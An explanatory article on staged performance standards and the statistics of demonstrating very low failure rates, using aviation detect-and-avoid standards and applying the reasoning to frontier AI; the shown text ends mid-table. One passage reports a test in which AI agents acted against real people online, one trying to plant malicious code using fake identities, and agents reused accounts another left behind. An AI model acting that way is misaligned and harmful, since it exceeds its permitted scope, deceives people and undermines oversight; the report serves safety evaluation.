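# Staged performance standards for AI systems whose failure rates are too low to measure directly

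## What a staged performance standard is

A staged performance standard is a set of requirements for what a system must achieve, issued in phases that each cover wider operating conditions than the last. Standards bodies use this approach when a failure would do great harm but happens too rarely for anyone to measure its rate by waiting for failures to occur. Each phase applies only to stated conditions and equipment, and engineers check whether a system meets it by measuring other quantities in place of accidents.

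The standard for uncrewed aircraft is a good first example. Aviation rules require a pilot to see and avoid other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of them, but leave the pilot to judge how far that is. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do this. Before large uncrewed aircraft could share the sky with airliners and private planes, somebody had to specify what a substitute for the pilot's eyes must do, and such equipment had not yet flown enough for anyone to count its failures. The substitute is called detect and avoid (DAA). RTCA, the American organisation whose committees write standards for aviation equipment, limited the first edition of its *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2017) to aircraft on their way to and from special use airspace or Class A, the controlled airspace above 18,000 feet. That edition left out small drones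 near the ground and the visual traffic pattern around an airport, and it assumed sensors that might weigh 200 pounds or more. The committee accepted these limits "to make the problem more manageable", according to Jack, Hardy and Hoffler in *Analysis of Influence of UAS Speed Range and Turn Performance*. The edition also assumed that the uncrewed aircraft would fly at between 40 and 200 knots when below 10,000 feet.

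### Performance standards and process standards

A performance standard specifies a result, while a process standard specifies how the work is done. For a bakery, "Every loaf weighs at least 400 grams" is a performance standard, and anyone with a scale can check it. "Staff calibrate the scales weekly and keep a log" is a process standard, and a bakery can meet it and still sell underweight loaves.

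EUROCAE (2020), RTCA's European counterpart, makes the same distinction in its list of document types. Its process standards describe methods that are not specific to any component, such as those for software development or environmental testing. Its equipment-level performance standards specify the minimum performance that will satisfy a regulation and the tests that demonstrate it.

To write a performance standard for DAA, the committee had to replace the pilot's judgement of "well clear" with numbers. In the definition Jack and colleagues give, an intruder breaks "well clear" when three conditions are met at once: it is within 450 feet vertically, it is on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and a measure of the time left before the closest approach has fallen to 35 seconds. Simulations could then test whether two aircraft stayed outside those limits, whatever algorithm the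 manufacturer chose.

The main government frameworks for AI, which *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reviews, mostly concern process. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, arrange human oversight and produce extensive technical documentation before the product reaches the market. The voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards institute, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company could do all of this without anyone stating how often its system is allowed to fail.

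AI rules probably took this form partly because requiring a company to keep documents avoids two difficulties of setting a performance standard. A performance standard needs a number, and choosing the number means saying in public how much harm is acceptable. It also needs a test that gives consistent results. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes to a prompt's form, but not its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

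### The aviation documents: OSED, MASPS and MOPS

Aviation committees spread a performance standard over several kinds of document, which run from the general to the particular.

The operational services and environment definition (OSED) comes first. It describes the service the equipment will provide and the environment it will work in. For DAA this is RTCA's *Operational Services and Environment Definition (OSED) for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023). The document is useful in large part because its numbered assumptions establish the environment in which the requirements are valid. It also sets operational requirements for people and systems outside the equipment, such as the training of remote pilots or the duties of air traffic controllers. Requirements on the equipment itself come later.

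The minimum aviation system performance standard, or MASPS, comes next. It covers the whole system, including any parts on the ground or in space, and divides the required performance among the components. Riedel (2025), in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, calls such standards solution-agnostic because they specify what the parts must achieve together but leave the choice of technology open. sUAS News' *ED-271A* (2024) describes a European example that covers remotely piloted aircraft flying under instrument flight rules in airspace Classes A to G, whereas the previous edition went only as far as Class C.

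The minimum operational performance standards, or MOPS, cover a particular piece of equipment, and here the technology does matter. They can specify details as fine as the length of a radio pulse and its tolerance, Riedel notes. RTCA's *Detect and Avoid (DAA) White Paper* (2014) said the organization's first DAA standard would set out the required performance, the environmental and operating conditions under which the equipment must reach it, and test procedures to demonstrate it. The committee would add tests on the installed equipment where bench tests could not demonstrate the required performance.

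Standards bodies don't always follow this order. For DAA, RTCA published MOPS for several components without ever issuing a MASPS, whereas EUROCAE started with the MASPS and in 2025 was still drafting the MOPS to go under it.

The scope statement of the 2017 edition records committee members' concern that no formal safety analysis had been available to guide the work, and that nobody had set a top-level performance requirement to which the detailed ones could be traced. One would expect to find such a requirement in a MASPS, the missing layer. The first edition therefore specified exactly when an alert must sound but had no agreed figure for how safe the whole arrangement had to be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ran its own safety panel alongside the committee. The simulation study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that supported the FAA's safety case and its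 order on DAA (Serres, 2022) appeared more than four years after the first edition and dealt with Phase 2.

### How a voluntary document gains force

RTCA's publication of a document does not make compliance mandatory. RTCA's *Standards & Guidance Materials Descriptions* recommends compliance as one means of assuring that equipment will work as intended, and the 2017 DAA standard leaves any regulatory use to government agencies.

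The FAA gives an RTCA document its regulatory force, usually through a Technical Standard Order (TSO). FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* defines a TSO as a minimum performance standard for a type of article, which may be a part, a material or an appliance. In outline, the FAA issues an order that names an RTCA document and the sections that apply. A manufacturer runs the tests in those sections and submits the results with a statement of conformance. If the FAA is satisfied, it grants an authorisation, which approves both the design and its production. Installing the article in an aircraft requires a separate FAA approval, which the FAA gives after the applicant has shown that the article meets the requirements of that particular aircraft model.

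FAA's draft order *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), which covers the radar that many DAA systems need, would make RTCA's recommendations mandatory. Under the order, new models "must meet" the standards in two named sections of RTCA's radar MOPS and must demonstrate that they do under the test conditions in a third. A manufacturer may apply to use another method if it can show an equivalent level of safety.

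The same draft also requires a process standard. Manufacturers must develop the radar's software according to DO-178C, RTCA's document on how to write airborne software, with more rigour the worse a failure would be. A radar that loses track of traffic without any warning counts as a "major" failure. Aviation uses both performance and process standards, probably because a software fault that occurs once in a million hours will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few hundred hours.

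Regulators can take years to adopt a standard. RTCA published the third revision of its DAA standard in September 2022 and an amendment in March 2025. The order that adopts both, TSO-C211a, dates from February 2026, according to an FAA (2026) status report. The December 2023 OSED had not yet been used at the time of that report, which gave June 2027 as the estimated date for the advisory circular that would use it. The regulator can also decline to use a document. The FAA (2025) stated that it would not, for the time being, reference an RTCA user guide on environmental testing.

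### Five basic terms

A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, measured in hours, trips or requests, for example. A lift that sticks twice in 10,000 trips has a failure rate of one in 5,000 trips. Levy and Perl give the aviation limit for a safety-critical function, such as flight control, as 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. A single unit would have to run for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

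The *confidence level* of a limit calculated from a test is how often the method would give a true limit if one repeated the whole test many times. Suppose a buyer strikes 30 matches from a large box and all of them light. If one match in ten were a dud, all 30 would light only about four times in a hundred (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The buyer can therefore claim, with about 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in ten are duds. To claim fewer than one in a million with the same confidence, the buyer would need to strike about three million matches without a dud, and testing on that scale starts to become too expensive.

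An *operating envelope* is the set of conditions within which people may use a system and for which its evidence is valid. A ladder's label may allow 150 kilograms on firm, level ground, but that limit doesn't apply on ice. NASA researchers Rorie, Monk and colleagues tested a DAA system outside its envelope in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*. They had 18 pilots fly simulated approaches to an airport with the Phase 1 system, which RTCA had not intended for use there. On one leg of the airport's traffic pattern, aircraft routinely fly half a nautical mile from the runway, while the system treated anything within 0.66 nautical miles horizontally as a possible threat. The pilots received frequent alerts about traffic that was safely separated, and found it hard to tell these from the alerts that mattered. Of the 472 aircraft that set off one of the two more serious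 kinds of alert, 176 (37 percent) came closer than "well clear" allows, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments away from airports. The researchers had scripted many of the conflicts, so the 37 percent doesn't predict the rate at real airports. Still, although the alerting rules were the ones written for Phase 1 and only the surroundings were new, Rorie and colleagues concluded that the Phase 1 definition of "well clear" was wrong for the area around an airport.

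A *proxy measure* is a quantity that people measure in place of a failure too rare to count. For example, a garage checks the depth of a tyre's tread instead of waiting for the car to skid. For mid-air collisions, the usual proxy is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A proxy is only as useful as its link to the real accident is strong, and it can miss some causes of failure, such as a nail in a tyre with good tread.

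A *phase* is one stage of the standard, with its own operating envelope, permitted equipment, requirements and tests. Many countries license young drivers in stages, first with an instructor in the car, then alone with restrictions, and finally without restrictions. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) sets out three phases for the DAA standard, and RTCA is still working on Phase 3.

### The tasks, in order

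The authors of a staged performance standard have five jobs to do.

1. Calculate how much testing it would take to demonstrate the failure rate directly. If the answer is affordable, they can simply test for it, and most of what follows becomes unnecessary.
2. Set the safety target, and choose a proxy measure for the failure if nobody can count the failure itself.
3. Divide the standard into phases by operating conditions and equipment.
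4. Verify that a system meets the requirements of a phase, by simulation and with sets of test cases.
5. Decide, from evidence gathered in use, whether to open the next phase.

Committees do not always keep to this order. The DAA committee had divided its work into phases and published the first while its members were still complaining that there was no overall target.

None of the government frameworks that Levy and Perl surveyed contains a comparable standard for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. They conclude that no major framework gives a measurable level of acceptable risk for any kind of AI, or a technical way to verify one. Their survey mainly covers public regulation as of early 2026, so it cannot rule out a later standard or one from an industry body. They propose a partly similar standard with a target, an operating envelope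 and a test. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies, and a statistical test would then put an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. The proposal's two stages are steps in certifying one system and do not widen its use over time. Levy and Perl try it out on an automatic brake for vehicles rather than on frontier AI.

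## Calculating how much testing a failure rate would need

The buyer who struck 30 matches was running a failure-free test, which uses a run of trials without a failure to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The same calculation works for any system and any rate.

### The failure-free test

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n trials and no failure wants the largest p at which so clean a result would still turn up 5 percent of the time. That p is the 95 percent upper limit, and it solves

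(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs more trials. The number of trials, n, must be large enough that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of failing once or not at all. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 for n gives about 4.74/p trials.

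| Limit to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.74 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.74 billion |

The tester has to choose between the two plans before starting. If the tester plans for no failures but would extend the test to the longer length after seeing one, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

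If each trial is an hour of running, one unit would need about 342,000 years to complete three billion trials. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, uses the same arithmetic, which is reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). For continuously running software at the highest of the standard's four safety levels, the annex gives 3 billion failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence and 4.6 billion for 99 percent.

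### Testing flight software

The classic calculation for life-critical software is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They took a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. They then calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure.

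| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the wait in proportion to their number, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even 10,000 copies would not be enough, because the time of one failure is weak evidence of the failure rate. Suppose the testers stop at the first failure and set their pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5 percent of the time. Butler and Finelli show that the testers would then accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Reducing that chance to about 1 percent requires waiting for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

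Testing many fresh copies also misses faults that take time to develop. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, then the counter wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A test that ran a million fresh copies once each would not find this fault.

### Why repairs and duplicate programs don't shorten the test

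Engineers normally test a program by running it until it fails, repairing the fault and running it again. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this history and extends the curve to estimate how reliable the latest version is, which might seem to make most of the testing unnecessary.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight computer that takes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

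Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. In one group of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

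Another proposal is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. This figure is calculated by multiplying the separate rates, so it doesn't require a trillion test runs.

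But the multiplication is only valid if the versions fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Voting still helps, and Daniels and Tudor cite an estimate, based on the same experiment, that three voting versions are five to nine times as reliable as one. But the target is often thousands of times beyond what anyone can test, so even a ninefold improvement is not enough.

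Testers could try to measure the coincident failures directly, but these can also be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, which a century of testing would probably not reveal. The same caution would apply to a developer who uses one AI model to check another's output and multiplies their error rates. The product is right only if the checker isn't especially likely to miss the cases that the other model gets wrong.

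### What a clean record predicts

A buyer may prefer to know how long a system will keep working, rather than an upper limit on how bad it might be. Littlewood and Strigini estimated this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a stated belief, called the prior, and revises it using the evidence.

They assumed that the system fails at some constant but unknown rate. Their prior treats every possible rate, from zero upwards, as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, high rates have become hard to believe, and averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives the chance of surviving another s hours:

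t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. A 95 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours requires 19,000 failure-free hours.

This prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives a rate between 0 and 1 failure an hour the same weight as a rate between 1,000 and 1,001. Nearly all the weight therefore lies on systems that would break down within seconds. The prior also has no highest rate, so its weights don't add up to one the way probabilities should. Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". They used it because a more common way of expressing ignorance gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. Their prior does agree with the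 failure-free test in that, after t hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is again about 3/t.

Bayesian methods that draw on evidence from earlier use can shorten a test, but that evidence has to be strong enough to supply most of the confidence in the system. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that must have an even chance of lasting a million hours and has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They looked for priors that would let an observer conclude that it meets the requirement. Under one such prior, the observer gives the system a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins, so the 1,000 hours add very little.

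A developer's good record is limited evidence that its next system will be acceptable. If a method has produced an acceptable system on each of n projects, and the observer started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance that the eleventh project will fail is one in twelve. The formula assumes that the projects are alike, which favors the developer when each new product is more capable than the last.

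### The miles a driverless car would need

The best-known application of this arithmetic to an AI system is Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Driving to Safety* calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
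|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, showing this would take 215 billion miles.

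By 2015, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the 3/p rule, that record puts an upper limit on the death rate of about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the rate for human drivers. That mileage could therefore give useful evidence about the crash rate but almost none about the death rate.

These figures apply to testing before the cars go on sale. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so together they cover 275 million miles in less than an hour. Evidence would build up quickly once driverless cars were common, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies before wide release, and regulations that authorities revise as the results come in.

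### What the formula assumes

The 3/p rule gives a minimum. Four conditions have to hold before even that number of trials is enough.

The trials must resemble real use. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Similarly, the questions a language model's developer wrote last year may not resemble what customers will ask next year, or what they will ask once the model can also send email.

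The trials must be independent. Many programs keep data from earlier runs, which can change the odds of failure in later ones. Test cases can also be too similar. A tester learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a thousand questions from different users.

The figure of 3/p trials assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the tester needs 6/p trials, and if they notice one in ten, 30/p. A car crash is easy to recognise, but it may take a doctor to spot a subtly wrong medical answer, and the tester often won't know what share of such errors the doctor misses.

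Finally, the system must stay the same throughout testing. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data, and that the result holds only for the tested version on the tested hardware. A model update therefore normally restarts the count. Keeping the earlier data is likely to be hard to justify for a retrained model, because nobody can identify which parts of its behaviour the retraining left unchanged.

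Suppose a company's model handles a million requests a day and the company replaces it every 30 days. Each version then handles 30 million requests in total. Even if the company checks all of them and finds no failures, it can claim only that the failure rate is below one in ten million, and not until the day it withdraws the model.

### Software whose reliability can be measured

Some engineers think this pessimism goes too far. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) draws on his work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to argue that a rough reliability figure is often obtainable and well worth having.

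His example has three components. A program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part has a failure rate of one in a hundred. The third component works alone and has a failure rate of one in 100,000. Analysts who have no figure for the program often enter an absurdly small one, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third component look like the weak point. But if the evidence supports only one in a hundred for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of one in 10,000, and engineers should start with that pair. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to show them where to start.

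Such an estimate can take little computing time. About 4.6 million tests without a failure support a claim, at 99 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Ashmore reports that his test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core while checking every answer. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could try them all within a day. Most of that time would be spent checking answers, and without the checks each core could run about a million cases a second.

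Butler and Finelli, though pessimistic about such testing, calculated that a system which receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of it if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years. They set the slower systems aside because flight controls receive inputs far more often. Ashmore agrees that real-time software is harder to test. For software that runs continuously, his 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing, which he says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

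Daniels and Tudor accept the statistics only in special cases, such as a simple safety interlock with no memory. They prefer to rely on careful development and on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company sells a formal-methods tool. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software written to aviation's process standard failed to implement its requirements. That is strong evidence for the process, but it took decades of flying to collect. It also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

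The two sides disagree less about numbers than about which programs meet the conditions. Testing can show a failure rate of one in a million uses for a small program that testers can run quickly and check automatically, but it can't show a rate of one in a billion hours for a flight computer. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, avoided this problem by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

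As with Ashmore's small programs, testers can run many copies of a language model at once, and faster than customers would use them. But nobody can try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word strings, so testers have to sample, and all four conditions apply.

### Which AI failures can be counted

Some failures of frontier AI are common enough to count in a modest test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an example on 4 August 2026, according to Cyber Daily. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented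 fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

Ten in 122 runs is 8.2 percent. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95 percent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. So 122 runs were enough to show that this behaviour was common in this test.

The test conditions limit how far the figure applies to other settings. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which is not how the public gets these models. Nobody told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

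The runs also violated the independence condition. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The Wilson interval is therefore probably too narrow.

The 8.2 percent rate pools results from the seven models AISI tested, so it does not describe any particular model. Based on AISI's figures, such incidents occurred in nine of 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21 percent, with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent, and in one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 combined runs, which supports only an upper limit of about 6.6 percent on their pooled rate.

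Suppose a model causes some severe harm once in 50 million uses. A test of 122 runs would miss it 99.9998 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take 150 million runs without the harm. At one minute per run, a hundred full-time reviewers would need more than 12 years to check them all. A service with millions of daily users would reach 150 million uses much sooner, but some of those users would suffer the harm.

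What testers can count depends on the price of a trial and of checking it as well as on the failure rate.

| Failure | Clean trials needed | Whether testers can count it |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten runs of an agent | about 30 | Yes, even if each run is long and a person reads the record |
| One in 100,000 short answers | about 300,000 | Yes, if a program can check the answers reliably |
| One severe harm in 50 million uses | about 150 million | Rarely before release; afterwards only if people notice and report it |
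| Harm from a hidden trigger or an attacker who searches for weak points | No fixed number | No, because ordinary use doesn't determine how often it happens |

The last row covers cases like one Daniels and Tudor describe, in which an attacker hides code in a program that works normally for years until the conditions the attacker chose occur. The attacker would expect the program to have a long record without failures before then.

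For severe but rare harms, researchers can reduce the number of trials with techniques such as importance sampling, which simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur, and methods that forecast a language model's rare outputs from its more common ones. Testers can also count an earlier, more frequent event than the harm itself. AISI found no real-world harm from any of its 122 runs, which alone supports only an upper limit of 2.4 percent on the rate of harm, or about one run in 41, but it could count attempts. To estimate the rate of harm from attempts, a tester would also need to know how often they succeed, and in several of AISI's cases an attempt failed only because a person happened to be suspicious.

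## Setting the safety target and choosing a proxy for it

Counting an earlier, more frequent event instead of the harm itself can make a test practical. Interpreting the count requires deciding how much harm is acceptable and working out how often the earlier event leads to it. Standards bodies state the acceptable level as either an absolute target, which limits how often the harm may happen, such as once in a billion hours, or a relative target, which limits the harm to a fraction of what would have happened without the system.

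### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from a simple division, which the European guidance on aircraft system safety, AMC 25.1309, sets out. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. Engineers could not have checked that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

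10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have ten times as many accidents as the regulators intended.

An absolute rate also doesn't account for the total amount of flying. At one accident per 10 million hours, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year has about one accident a year. If the fleet flies ten times as much, it has about ten accidents a year and still meets the target.

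A relative target is much easier to check than an absolute one, because a simulation can run the same encounters with and without the system. But it leaves out the starting risk. If a system prevents 90 percent of collisions, a rate of one per million hours falls to one per 10 million, and a rate of one per 10,000 hours falls to one per 100,000. The result also depends on what the system is compared with. For detect and avoid (DAA), "without the system" means that the drone continues on its path without trying to avoid other aircraft, which is a much lower standard than a human pilot.

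### From near misses to collisions

The relative target for DAA is the risk ratio. Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, define it as

risk ratio = P(NMAC in an encounter, with the system) / P(NMAC in an encounter, without it)

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90 percent of the NMACs, and a ratio above 1 means it adds to them. Serres and colleagues use NMACs instead of collisions so that they don't have to model every aircraft's shape.

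Some of the remaining NMACs would have happened anyway and the system failed to prevent them, while others happened only because the system told an aircraft to manoeuvre. Riedel cites the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, as one that a system induced. Two airliners were at the same altitude, and a controller told one to descend. The collision-avoidance equipment told that aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed the controller. A risk ratio of 0.1 might mean that 10 of 100 NMACs still happen, or that four still happen and the system has caused six new ones. Serres and colleagues therefore report the two kinds separately.

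Three factors link the risk ratio to the rate of collisions:

collisions per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × risk ratio × P(collision given an NMAC)

A dangerous encounter here is one that would become an NMAC if the system did nothing. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Case | Dangerous encounters | Risk ratio | P(collision given an NMAC) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million hours |
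| Three times the traffic conflicts | 3 in 100,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 in 10 million hours |
| The system is worse than the simulation showed | 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 in 10 million hours |
| Every factor is twice as bad | 2 in 100,000 hours | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 in 10 million hours |

An error in any one factor changes the result by the same proportion, and errors in several factors multiply. The manufacturer can improve only the risk ratio. The number of dangerous encounters depends mostly on where and when people fly, which is one reason a standard needs an operating envelope.

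The last factor depends on the size of the aircraft. Serres and colleagues describe a rough test that counts two aircraft as colliding if the horizontal distance between them is less than half the sum of their wingspans and the vertical distance is less than half the sum of their heights. Suppose the distances at which aircraft pass each other in an NMAC are spread evenly over the 500 feet horizontally and the 100 feet vertically. For two light aircraft with 36-foot wingspans and a height of 9 feet, the chance of a collision is 36/500 × 9/100, or about 1 in 150. For two airliners with 200-foot wingspans and a height of 55 feet, it is 200/500 × 55/100, or more than 1 in 5. These figures are crude because real distances are not spread evenly, but they show that an NMAC can be over 30 times as likely to be a collision for one pair of aircraft as for another.

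### The well-clear boundary

DAA standards also measure how often an aircraft crosses an outer boundary, the limit of "well clear". The loss-of-well-clear ratio has the same form as the risk ratio:

loss-of-well-clear ratio = P(loss of well clear in an encounter, with the system) / P(loss of well clear in an encounter, without it)

Serres and colleagues used the boundaries from DO-365B, the 2021 revision of RTCA's DAA standard. A cooperative aircraft carries equipment that helps others find it, either a transponder, which replies to radio queries, or ADS-B, which broadcasts the aircraft's position.

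| Situation | Predicted horizontal miss distance | Current vertical separation | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, cooperative aircraft | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| En route, non-cooperative aircraft | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | 0 seconds |
| Near an airport | 1,500 feet | 450 feet | 0 seconds |

The first row has the same limits as the Phase 1 definition, and an aircraft still loses well clear only when all three quantities are within their limits at once. The *predicted horizontal miss distance* assumes that both aircraft keep their present course and speed, so it excludes fast approaching traffic that will pass far to the side. The *vertical separation* involves no prediction.

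*Modified tau* is roughly the time left before the closest approach. For two aircraft a horizontal distance r apart and closing at speed c, it is

(r² − D²) / (r × c)

where D is the miss-distance limit from the same row of the table. Once the aircraft are within D of each other, modified tau is zero.

The D² term accounts for slow approaches. When two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 400 feet a second, modified tau falls to 35 seconds when they are about 15,000 feet apart. If one is overtaking the other at 20 feet a second, the plain time to collision doesn't fall to 35 seconds until they are 700 feet apart, which is almost an NMAC. Modified tau falls to 35 seconds at about 4,400 feet.

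A time limit of zero seconds makes the boundary a fixed distance for approaching aircraft. The distance is shorter for non-cooperative traffic probably because of the limits of radar, which has to detect aircraft that don't transmit their position. The 1,500-foot limit near an airport excludes aircraft on the leg of the traffic pattern that caused frequent alerts in Rorie and colleagues' experiment.

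The two ratios together show when the system acts. A drone that flew straight at other aircraft and swerved at the last moment could have a low NMAC risk ratio, but it would alarm pilots and leave no time to recover from a missed detection or a late command. The study of human pilots described below used 10,000 simulated encounters that would produce 7,123 losses of well clear and 2,709 NMACs if nobody reacted. A last-moment system might cut the NMACs to 488, a risk ratio of 0.18, without preventing any of the losses of well clear.

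The outer boundary also gives analysts more events to count, and they can grade those events by severity. Serres and colleagues set out a five-step scale. The first and mildest step is a plain loss of well clear. The second covers encounters that either go at least halfway into the protected volume or have a relative speed of at least 205 knots, and the third covers encounters that meet both conditions. The fourth is an NMAC and the fifth is a collision. The study counted events up to the NMAC but did not calculate collisions.

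### The ratios in ASTM F3442

ASTM, an American standards organisation, sets separate requirements for smaller drones in its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), or F3442. The specification applies to uncrewed aircraft up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots, mostly at low altitude and where crewed aircraft are uncommon.

| Other aircraft | Highest NMAC risk ratio | Highest loss-of-well-clear ratio |
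|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position by ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
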